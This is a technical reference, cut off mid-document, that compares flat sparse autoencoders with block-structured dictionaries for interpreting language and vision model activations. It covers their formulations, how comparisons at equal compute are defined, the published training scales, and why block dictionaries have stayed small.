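# Comparing structured and flat sparse dictionaries at equal compute

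## Flat and structured dictionaries, and what an equal-budget comparison asks

A sparse dictionary is a tool for analyzing the internal state of a neural network. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of $d$ numbers for every token, called the token's activation. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has $d = 768$, and Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, has $d = 4096$. These numbers are hard to interpret individually, so a dictionary rewrites the activation as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that each part represents something a person can name.

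Superposition is the usual explanation for why the raw numbers are so hard to read. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the idea that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. A model can do this by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with each other, but the interference stays small as long as few of them are present on any one token.

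### The flat dictionary

The ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) follows directly from this picture. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - c) + e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder $E$ turns it into $m$ numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The result $z$ is the code. The decoder $D$ has $m$ columns, each a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the columns in the amounts that the code gives. The vectors $c$ and $e$ are learned offsets. Since $m$ is much larger than $d$, the dictionary has columns to spare, and training has to keep most of them off. The loss is

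$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on the total size of the code. The number of nonzero entries in $z$ goes by the name $L_0$.

The sparsity penalty also shrinks every active entry toward zero. Gao and colleagues therefore replace it with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. This fixes $L_0$ at $k$ and leaves reconstruction error as the only term in the loss. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active entries than others.

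Codes of this kind are non-negative. The TopK formula does not require this, but Gao and colleagues add a ReLU in their software and report that it makes no visible difference, because the largest entries are almost always positive. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat both the ReLU and the TopK encoder as projections onto a set of non-negative codes. Because the coefficients are non-negative, two perpendicular columns reach only a quarter of the plane they span, a wedge called a cone.

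### Why one direction may be too few

The months of the year are the standard hard case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B activations for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order. Their interventions also suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as counting four months on from October. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they vary independently, and a list of dog breeds with one direction each might be reducible because the breeds are never active together.

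A circle spans a plane, so a dictionary needs more than one column to reproduce all of it. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, and the dictionary's only column points at January. The dictionary reproduces January exactly and, with a negative coefficient, July. April and October are at right angles to the column, so their best coefficient is zero and the dictionary misses them. Two perpendicular columns with signed coefficients can reproduce every point on the ring. With non-negative coefficients, the dictionary needs three columns, spaced 120 degrees apart, and at most two are active at once.

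So a flat dictionary is perfectly able to hold the months. The trouble comes from training it to be sparse. Take a point halfway between two perpendicular columns: it needs a coefficient of about 0.71 on each, which costs $1.41\lambda$ under the penalty above, whereas a third column aimed straight at the point costs only $\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this for a feature that fills a whole sphere in its subspace: for a small enough penalty, an extra column lowers the loss even when the existing columns already span everything. (The proof concerns the $L_1$ penalty and does not carry over to TopK.)

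How many columns does a ring absorb if only one may be active at a time? With $N$ signed columns spaced evenly, the worst-placed point lies $\pi/2N$ radians from the nearest line, and the error there is $\sin(\pi/2N)$. That means 16 columns for an error of 10 percent and 158 for 1 percent. Dalili and Mahdavi give the general lower bound. For a feature of dimension $r$ and radius $t$, with at most $k < r$ columns active for it, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires at least

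$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r-k)/k}$$

columns, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For the ring ($r = 2$, $k = 1$) the exponent is 1, as in the arithmetic above. For a six-dimensional feature with one active column it is 5. Once $k$ reaches $r$, a basis of $r$ columns does the job with no error.

Flat SAEs sometimes split one concept over many units, which is called feature splitting. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected units that respond to month names and found 77 in an existing flat SAE, compared with 8 blocks in their own dictionary, one of which holds the full ring of months. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a flat SAE can represent such a shape. It can use a small fixed group of columns that span the shape (capture), or many columns that each fire on one stretch of it (tiling).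 The SAEs they examined did some of both, with redundant columns, which they call dilution.

The lower bound may not apply to the weekday ring, because it assumes that the feature takes every value in some patch of its subspace, which for a circle means a continuous arc. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that assumption on the days of the week and found little support for it. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They also found nothing that occupies the gaps between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time to the sentence shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and adding "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Bhalla and colleagues did see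 smooth changes in the output when they steered between weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they steered at a late layer, so the result may depend on the layer's depth.

Gupta and colleagues tested weekdays but not months. If months behave the same way, a flat dictionary could reproduce all twelve states exactly with twelve columns, one active at a time, and would need no further splitting. The twelve states would still lie in a plane, so a block could represent them with two coordinates and preserve their order. But the argument for the block would then be that it is more compact and easier to read, not that a flat dictionary needs ever more columns.

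### The block dictionary

A block dictionary starts from a different guess about what activations are made of. Bhalla and colleagues call it the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a low-dimensional shape, such as the ring of months. A small set $S$ of concepts is present on a given token, and each contributes one point from its own shape. If every shape is a ray, the model reduces to the flat one. Bhalla and colleagues propose the model as a working hypothesis and do not claim that real networks fit it.

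Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary, SASA, shows the mechanics in their simplest form. A linear encoder computes $p = Ex$, which has $m$ entries, and no ReLU follows. The next step cuts $p$ into $G$ blocks $p_1, \dots, p_G$ of $b$ entries each, so that $m = Gb$, and takes the length $\|p_g\|_2$ of each block. The $s$ longest blocks pass through unchanged and the rest become zero:

$$z_g = \begin{cases} p_g & \text{if } \|p_g\|_2 \text{ is among the } s \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

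A linear decoder then sums the blocks' contributions, $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$, where $D_g$ holds the $b$ columns of block $g$. For a block that has learned the months, the length of $z_g$ indicates whether a month is present, and its angle indicates which one.

The codes here are signed. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea for vision models under the name block-sparse featurizers. They leave out the ReLU on purpose because it would confine each block to a cone inside its subspace. They also point out that a block's individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, since rotating the columns of $D_g$ and counter-rotating $z_g$ changes neither the contribution nor its length. The dictionary learns the subspace, so they run a principal component analysis on a block's contributions before interpreting the block.

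Setting $b = 1$ gives a flat dictionary with signed codes, because the length of a one-entry block is its absolute value. One column can therefore represent two opposite directions, which would take two columns in an SAE with non-negative codes. Fel and colleagues use this $b = 1$ dictionary as their SAE baseline in at least some experiments. It isolates the effect of block size, but it differs from the SAEs that most people train.

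The main variants differ in how they choose and constrain blocks. The group-lasso version replaces the fixed count $s$ with a penalty on the sum of the block lengths. It multiplies each $z_g$ by $\max(1 - \theta/\|z_g\|_2,\, 0)$, which shortens every block by a threshold $\theta$ and sets blocks no longer than $\theta$ to zero. The Grassmannian version requires the columns within a block to be perpendicular and of unit length, and its encoder is the transposed decoder scaled by one learned number. SASA adds a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of $D_gE_g$, where $E_g$ is the block's part of the encoder. This pushes a block to use fewer of its $b$ dimensions when the concept occupies fewer. Something like this seems useful because $b$ is the same for every block, while concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy, as Hindupur and colleagues stress.

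### Nested, routed and mixture dictionaries

"Structured" can also describe three other designs, which are easy to confuse with blocks.

A nested dictionary puts its columns in order of generality. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$ and require the first $m_i$ columns to reconstruct the activation on their own, for every $i$:

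$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - (D_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} + c)\|_2^2,$$

plus an auxiliary term that the training of flat SAEs also uses. The target is feature absorption. In their example, a unit for female names stops firing on "Lily" because a special "Lily" unit has taken over that case, which leaves a hole in the general concept. The early columns of a nested dictionary have to manage without the later ones, so they have less reason to develop such holes. Any column may still be active alongside any other, though, and for that reason a Matryoshka SAE counts as flat in what follows.

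Routing saves computation. The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues consists of $N$ small SAEs, or experts, and a router that assigns a probability $p_i(x)$ to each. Only the most probable expert $i^*$ runs:

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, D_{i^*}\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(E_{i^*}(x - c)\big) + c.$$

This restricts which columns can be active together, since all of them must come from one expert. Within the expert, each column still switches on and off separately, and an expert holds hundreds or thousands of columns, while a block holds a handful. A concept that appears in many kinds of text may need a copy in several experts. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) relaxes the restriction by running two or more experts and applying one TopK across all their columns.

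The mixture of factor analyzers looks most like a block dictionary and rests on the most different assumption. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activation space as $G$ regions, each with a centre $\mu_g$ and $b$ directions of local variation. An activation comes from one region:

$$x = \mu_g + D_g z_g + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise. Given an activation, Bayes' rule yields a responsibility $r_g(x)$ for each region, the probability that the region produced it, and the reconstruction is $\sum_g r_g(x)(\mu_g + D_g z_g)$. The responsibilities sum to one.

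Because of that last constraint, a mixture chooses among regions, whereas a block dictionary sums subspaces. Suppose a token is a month name in a French contract, and that month, language and genre each have a plane. A block dictionary switches on three blocks and adds their contributions at full strength. In a mixture, responsibilities of one third each would mean uncertainty about which region the token came from, and each region's contribution would be scaled to a third of its size. To represent the combination properly, the mixture needs a separate region for it. With 100 concepts that occur three at a time, a block dictionary needs 100 blocks, while a mixture with one region per combination needs 161,700 regions.

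Fel and colleagues tested this on synthetic sums of known shapes. The mixture recovered the individual shapes poorly, but did much better when they decoded its subspaces additively. Because they built the data as sums, the test shows what happens if activations are additive, but not whether they are. Unlike a block dictionary, a mixture also has a centre for each region, which suits concepts that form clusters away from the origin.

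### What "the same budget" means

Each of these designs is a guess about how a model organises its activations. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, think block sparsity is unlikely to be the right guess everywhere. The rest of this reference covers the empirical question of whether a flat or a block dictionary gives the better account of the model at the same budget.

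Reconstruction improves with dictionary size almost regardless of the dictionary's merit, so a comparison has to specify the budget. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active column can reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. They also warn that comparing reconstruction error across different widths is unfair even between flat SAEs. Mudide and colleagues therefore had to run two comparisons. In one, the Switch SAE used the same computation per token as the flat SAE and had $N$ times as many columns. In the other, it had the same number of columns and used about $N$ times less computation.

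The ambiguity is worse with blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary for GPT-2 small has $m = 24{,}576$ columns in $G = 4{,}096$ blocks of $b = 6$, with $s = 20$ blocks, or 120 dimensions, active per token. They compare it with flat SAEs of the same width and a target $L_0$ of 120. Each model has about 37.7 million encoder and decoder weights and uses the same number of coordinates per token. But a person reading the codes has to interpret 20 active units in the block code and 120 in the flat one, and might reasonably call a flat SAE with $L_0 = 20$ the equal match.

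A third standard is the number of bits needed to state which units are active. The block dictionary needs $\log_2\binom{4096}{20}$, about 179 bits, and the flat one with 120 active columns needs $\log_2\binom{24576}{120}$, about 1,089 bits. With 179 bits, the flat dictionary can have only 15 active columns. This standard heavily favours the block dictionary because it leaves out the bits needed for the coefficients, and the block dictionary has 120 coefficients while the flat one has 15. The same block dictionary can therefore be compared with a flat one that has 120, 20 or 15 active columns, depending on what is held fixed.

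## How large each kind of dictionary has been trained

The largest flat dictionaries have tens of millions of columns. The widest block dictionary with a published size has 131,072 and was trained on a vision model. The widest for a language model has 49,152. As far as the published record shows, no block dictionary has reached frontier scale, meaning a million or more columns on a model near the frontier of its time. The same claim about nested dictionaries needs a qualification. The size of the gap between flat and structured dictionaries also depends a lot on whether one counts columns, tokens or weights.

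### Flat dictionaries

The widest dictionary to date had 34 million columns, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained it in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, as one of three dictionaries for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In the same year, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million columns on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens.

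About 65 percent of the columns in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not fire once on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 7 percent in OpenAI's. Anthropic's dictionary is wider, but it has only about 12 million working columns, while OpenAI's has roughly 15 million.

Google DeepMind has since released some of the widest dictionaries available for public download. *Gemma Scope* (2024), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues, covers Gemma 2, a family of open models. It contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million columns in total, roughly as many as Anthropic's largest single dictionary. The whole project used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. According to AlphaNeural's copy of Google's model card, three layers of the 2B model and three of the 9B model have dictionaries with 1,048,576 columns, each trained on 16 billion tokens. For the 27B model,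 the width is only 131,072 columns. One layer of the 2B model has a dictionary at every power of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576 columns, so researchers can study the effect of width over a 64-fold range.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, extended the million-column size to the 27B model. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 19 December 2025. It covers the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The million-column SAEs all read the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to. They sit at four depths in each model and come with three sparsity targets, so a full grid would hold 60 SAEs. Each also has a second version fine-tuned on the chat-trained variant of the same model.

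These are JumpReLU SAEs, which give every column its own learned threshold and leave an entry unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. The number of active columns therefore varies from token to token, and the loss steers the average toward a target $L^\star$:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\|z\|_0 - L^\star\big)^2.$$

For the million-column dictionaries, $L^\star$ is 10, 50 or 150. McDougall and colleagues give no token count, but they say they describe only what differs from the first release, so 16 billion tokens per million-column dictionary is a reasonable guess.

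The dictionaries released in 2026 are narrower. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, using 5 to 9 billion tokens, and none of the SAEs has more than about 65,000 columns. The "millions" in the title is the total across all the SAEs. The 1.7B model alone accounts for about 5.5 million columns, from 28 layers with three sites per layer and 65,536 columns per site. In their comparison of open releases, the widest dictionaries have 128,000 columns for Llama Scope and 80,000 for Qwen-Scope. They list Gemma Scope 2 at 256,000, which leaves out its million-column dictionaries. The open projects of 2026 have therefore used their compute to cover many layers and sites, with dictionaries that were exceeded in width by those of 2024 by a factor of a hundred or more.

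Extra width did not always help the SAEs, either. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, the 65,000-column SAEs recovered the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16,000-column ones did at the same $L_0$. He et al. suggest that the wider dictionaries are more affected by feature splitting and absorption, though they did not test this.

### Block dictionaries

*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a 2025 post by a co-author of the paper on circular months and weekdays, describes the earliest publicly documented attempt on a language model. In the summer of 2024, the co-author worked with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann to train on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, with columns grouped in pairs ($b = 2$). The post gives no width or token count for those runs.

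Dalili and Mahdavi trained the largest block dictionaries on language models. For GPT-2 small, they trained SASA at widths of 12,288, 24,576 and 49,152 columns, in blocks of six. The main comparison, at the middle width, used 300 million tokens. For Mistral-7B, they trained 4,096 blocks of eight, or 32,768 columns, on 500 million tokens, with ten blocks active at a time. Every run fitted on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The published flat SAE they compare with on Mistral-7B has twice as many columns (65,536) and was trained on twice as many tokens (one billion), though it is still modest by the standards of 2024.

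The widest block dictionaries belong to Fel and colleagues, who trained theirs on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. They used its ViT-B version, which has $d = 768$ like GPT-2 small, and took the activations of image patches at the final layer. Their experiment is a grid:

- block sizes $b$ of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32;
- 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768 blocks;
- 8, 16, 32 or 64 active blocks.

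They dropped any combination with more than 160,000 columns or more than 400 active dimensions, which left 96 configurations for each of their three designs, or 288 in all. The largest remaining size is 131,072 columns, which the grid reaches in four ways, from 32,768 blocks of four to 4,096 blocks of 32.

The grid fixes the number of blocks, so the flat baseline ($b = 1$) has at most 32,768 columns, a quarter as many as the widest block dictionary.

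Francel's SMixAE (2026) is a fourth design whose units have several dimensions. Fel and colleagues describe it as a method for language models and ran it on synthetic data, but they don't give the size of Francel's original, so this section doesn't rank it.

### The record side by side

The table lists the widest configuration from each project, plus the smaller SASA run whose token count is known. Active dimensions are $L_0$ for a flat dictionary and $sb$ for a block one. A dash marks a cell with no firm figure.

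| Source | Subject model | $d$ | Width $m$ | Active dimensions | Training tokens | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | | | | | | |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 16 million | – | 40 billion | 2024 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | – | 34 million | under 300 | – | 2024 |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | – | 16 billion | 2024 |
| McDougall and colleagues (nested) | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | about 1 million | 10, 50 or 150 | – | 2025 |
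| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | about 65,000 | 160 | 9 billion | 2026 |
| **Block** | | | | | | |
| *Negative Results on Group SAEs* | GPT-2 | 768 | – | – | – | 2025 |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 60 to 240 | 300 million | 2026 |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | GPT-2 small | 768 | 49,152 | 60 to 240 | – | 2026 |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 80 | 500 million | 2026 |
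| Fel and colleagues | DINOv3 ViT-B | 768 | 131,072 | 32 to 256 | image patches, three passes | 2026 |

### How big the gap is

The Claude dictionary has about 260 times as many columns as the widest block dictionary and about 690 times as many as the widest block dictionary trained on a language model. The million-column Gemma dictionaries have 8 and 21 times as many, respectively.

The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 80 times as many tokens as the SASA dictionary for Mistral-7B, and the million-column Gemma 2 dictionaries were trained on 32 times as many. But those Gemma dictionaries are also 32 times as wide as the SASA dictionary, so both had about 15,000 training tokens per column, compared with about 2,500 for the GPT-4 dictionary. By this crude measure, SASA was not short of data for its width.

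Multiplying weights by tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute. A million-column dictionary on Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion encoder and decoder weights, and SASA on Mistral-7B has about 268 million. The Gemma dictionary was also trained on 32 times as many tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 900 times as large. This estimate excludes the compute used to run the language model to produce the activations.

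Mistral-7B is the largest language model in the table with a block dictionary. Gemma 3 27B, which has a flat dictionary, has about four times as many parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the size ratio can't be computed for those models. The widest block dictionaries were trained on the smallest models, DINOv3 ViT-B (about 86 million parameters) and GPT-2 small (about 124 million).

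Some of the difference in width simply reflects the difference in $d$. A model with longer activation vectors plausibly needs more columns, so it makes sense to look at $m/d$ as well. For the million-column dictionary on Gemma 3 27B this ratio is about 195, and for the widest block dictionary on DINOv3 it is 171. By this measure the vision dictionary has nearly caught up. SASA has not: its ratio is 64 on GPT-2 small and only 8 on Mistral-7B. (Then again, the flat dictionary that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, which has the same $d$ as Mistral-7B, has a ratio of just 16. A block dictionary on a 7B model is within a factor of two of a current open release in width, though it had 18 times fewer tokens.)

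Columns may also not be the right thing to count. The Group SAE post includes an experiment on synthetic data made of 1,600 circles embedded in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present in each sample. Two flat SAEs, one with 12,800 columns and one with 25,600, both found the circles, but the wider one used about twice as many columns on each, dividing the same circles more finely. If something similar happens in language models, a million flat columns represent well under a million concepts, and the gap in columns between flat and structured dictionaries exaggerates the gap in coverage. Counting each block as one unit instead makes the gap look larger, because the widest block dictionaries have at most 32,768 blocks, about a thousandth of the number of units in the Claude dictionary.

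Hobby-scale work on flat dictionaries is a better comparison for SASA. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shares a set of nested dictionaries with 32,768 columns, trained on 750 million tokens. They are as wide as SASA's dictionary on Mistral-7B and were trained on 50% more tokens.

### The form in which the claim holds

Whether any structured dictionary has reached frontier scale depends partly on Gemma Scope 2, because its SAEs are nested. The technical paper mentions this only briefly. The loss printed there has no nested terms, but McDougall and colleagues say that they first tried to build dictionaries spanning several layers by joining prefixes of the single-layer SAEs, an idea that came from their use of Matryoshka training. Taking a prefix makes sense only if the columns have an order. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page confirms the nesting, listing Matryoshka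 training as a feature of the release.

So nested dictionaries have been trained with a million columns, on a model with 27 billion parameters. If Matryoshka SAEs count as structured, the claim is false for width. This report counts them as flat, so the claim holds, but only for block structure. It does not extend to routed designs such as the Switch SAE.

The second half of the definition of frontier scale excludes Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model that was not near the frontier when its dictionaries came out in December 2025. In the table, only the GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries meet both conditions. Both are flat and date from 2024, and the models are now old. McDougall and colleagues point to Anthropic's later work on cross-layer transcoders, but these reproduce what a model's layers compute instead of reconstructing the activations at one point, so they do not add a row.

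No block dictionary with a size published by mid-2026 reaches a million columns or was trained on a model near the frontier. A single well-funded run could make this false, and all the block work above except the Group SAE post appeared in 2026.

### Published and trained are different things

The Group SAE project shows why a lack of published block dictionaries doesn't mean that none have been trained. The team spent about three months on it, found nothing compelling and dropped it. They published a write-up almost a year later because several other people wanted to try the same thing. One reader replied that they had also experimented with group sparsity, struggled to get it working on toy problems and moved on. Unpublished block dictionaries therefore certainly exist at small scale, and those with disappointing results are more likely to have stayed unpublished.

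There is little evidence about whether anyone has trained a block dictionary at frontier scale. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe their GPT-4 and Claude dictionaries, but a lab that trained a block dictionary on its own best model would have no obligation to say so. Many of Fel's co-authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that may have trained dictionaries larger than the paper's cap of 160,000 columns, since the cap was a rule for trimming their grid. McDougall and colleagues at Google write that they are less excited about basic research into new SAE architectures than about using the dictionaries they have, which makes a large unreported block dictionary there somewhat less likely.

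## Why block dictionaries have stayed small

Nobody has published a failed attempt at a million-column block dictionary, so any explanation has to rely on small runs and researchers' stated priorities. Two problems have appeared in small runs. Training tends to spread a concept over several blocks, and a fixed block size suits only some concepts. The idea that blocks are harder to run on hardware is conjecture, and most of the arithmetic contradicts it. Incentives probably mattered at least as much, because few people with large budgets had a reason to build a large block dictionary.

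### The 2024 experiments

The team behind *Negative Results on Group SAEs* kept the ordinary SAE and changed only the sparsity penalty. In place of $\lambda\|z\|_1$ they charged

$$\lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} \|z_g\|_2,$$

with the columns in pairs. Two columns that fire together at strength 1 cost $1.41\lambda$ if they share a block and $2\lambda$ if they don't, so the loss is lower when columns that often fire together share a block.

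They first tried this on the 1,600 synthetic circles described earlier, each built from two random unit vectors. Flat SAEs had recovered only about half of the variance in these data. The pairs did recover the planes of the circles, but the two columns in each pair came out as copies of the same vector. This happened because duplicate columns lower the penalty, which is $c\lambda$ when one column contributes an amount $c$ but only $0.71c\lambda$ when two identical columns contribute $c/2$ each. The team then added a penalty on positive dot products between columns in the same block, and the columns became perpendicular.

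Several blocks still represented each circle, and the team never really solved that problem. It arose partly because the codes were non-negative, so a single two-column block could not represent a whole circle. Two blocks pointing in opposite directions can, but half of the circle then needs both at once, which raises the penalty by up to 41 percent. Four blocks, one for each quadrant, avoid this increase. The block penalty therefore favours extra blocks on a circle much as the $L_1$ penalty favours extra columns.

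The most important result for larger dictionaries comes from an experiment in which a model was trained on synthetic data, its columns were permuted into the wrong blocks, and training was resumed. The model did not recover the correct pairs. Putting related columns in the same block would lower the loss, but no small change to the weights moves a column from one block to another, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow toward the correct grouping. The post suggests that the circles may have worked only because the data were simple enough for columns to learn their planes in pairs from the start, and it expresses less confidence that this happens with real text.

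The results on GPT-2 were modest. At the same sparsity, the Group SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE and had a slightly higher CE score (the share of the model's next-token performance that remains when reconstructions replace the activations). The two columns in a block often fired on the same tokens. To look for the ring of months, the team took the 25 columns in each dictionary that responded most to month names. Both sets reproduced a circle, and both needed many columns to do it. Many of the Group SAE's columns fired on several neighbouring months, while the flat columns mostly fired on one. About half of the Group SAE's 25 columns had their block partner in the set. A TopK version worked badly, and the team didn't investigate why.

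### What the newer methods changed

Block dictionaries do train now. The table sets the 2024 design beside SASA and the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues.

| | Group SAE | SASA | Block-sparse featurizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | non-negative | signed | signed |
| What switches a block on | each column's own ReLU | length among the $s$ largest | length among the $s$ largest, or above a learned threshold |
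| Guard against duplicate columns | charge on positive dot products | none | perpendicular columns, in the Grassmannian version |
| Help for dead units | none reported | auxiliary loss on dead coordinates | scaled initial encoder, auxiliary loss on runner-up blocks |

SASA is the closest match to the failed TopK runs, as it also uses TopK blocks on layer 7 of GPT-2. Block size can't explain why SASA succeeded where those runs failed, because Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA with pairs. At 12,288 columns and 120 active dimensions, pairs had a CE score of 99.0 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for blocks of six. The remaining possible explanations are signed codes, the auxiliary loss, normalised inputs and the training budget, but no published experiment on GPT-2 separates their effects.

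Tests on synthetic data narrow the list of possible causes somewhat. Fel and colleagues built samples from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four features in each sample. For every feature, they picked the block whose firing best predicted it and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reproduced. Their three designs scored an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a flat TopK dictionary and 0.99 for a decomposition that knows the true subspaces. One of the three, the group-lasso version, penalizes block length much as the Group SAE did, so the penalty can't have been the whole problem. Perpendicular columns don't seem essential, since the version with free columns did about as well as the Grassmannian one.

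Signed codes look like the most important difference, but the experiment that tested them also changed how units are selected. SMixAE, one of several other designs with multi-dimensional units, passes its input through a rectifier that shrinks negative values and selects units across a whole batch. Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and selected the longest blocks on each sample instead. Recovery rose from 0.71 to 0.85, but it is unclear how much each change contributed.

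The newer test is also much easier than the old one. In the old test, the planes of 1,600 circles add up to 3,200 dimensions inside a 200-dimensional space, a ratio of 16 to 1, and a typical sample uses 32 of those dimensions at once. In the newer test, the 128 features need about 240 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space, a ratio of less than 2 to 1, and a typical sample uses seven or eight. Training a signed block dictionary on the 1,600 circles would take little compute and would show whether the old failure has gone away.

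### Blocks still split concepts

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained the Grassmannian version of the block-sparse featurizer on the easier kind of data with ten random seeds, using 256 blocks of three columns. Mean recovery was 0.77, well below the best-tuned results of Fel and colleagues. Straight lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block. Other shapes ended up in one block under some seeds and two under others, and sometimes even eight blocks were not enough to recover them. Every feature landed in a single block under at least one seed, so one block can hold any of these shapes, but whether it does seems to depend on how training starts.

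Changing the size of the dictionary didn't stop the splitting, which continued with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would have allowed exactly one block per feature. Letting more blocks be active made the splitting worse, and at $s = 8$ every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram then followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair learn the same feature at around the third epoch, and their subspaces grow more alike for a while. The subspaces then move apart until they are nearly perpendicular, with each block covering variation that the other misses. At that point removing either block would raise the loss, so the split is permanent. Jerpelea and Ananthram offer this explanation tentatively and admit that they don't fully understand the effect. They also ran ablations on the auxiliary loss and on a schedule that changes $s$ during training, and neither contributed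 significantly to splitting.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how blocks are chosen:

1. It goes through a sample's blocks from longest to shortest and accepts them until $s$ are active.
2. It skips any block whose subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with one already accepted, and credits the accepted block with a win.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever passes 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the feature for good.

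Competition between blocks begins after about 16 epochs, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features. On synthetic data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

Splitting also occurs in real models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block dictionaries on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a feature's causal effect.

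Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, use labels to keep each concept together in one block. Working with DINOv3, they start each block from the main directions of image patches that show one kind of object. They first train for reconstruction alone, then add losses that reward a block for reproducing and locating its object. The most informative baseline uses the same object losses but not the guided start or the automatic loss weighting. AI reviewers looked at pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block, and judged that the two shared a specific meaning in 93.4 percent of pairs for the full method and 67.9 percent for the baseline. As in the shuffle experiment, where the columns start has a large influence on where they end up. However, the method used outlines of objects in 2,000 images to guide 75 blocks, and nobody has labels like that for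 a million concepts in text, so it looks unpromising as a way to scale.

Splitting is well documented, but only at small sizes, and no one has measured whether it gets better or worse as the number of blocks grows. Splitting alone does not explain the gap in size, because flat dictionaries also split concepts and laboratories still trained them with millions of columns.

### One block size for every concept

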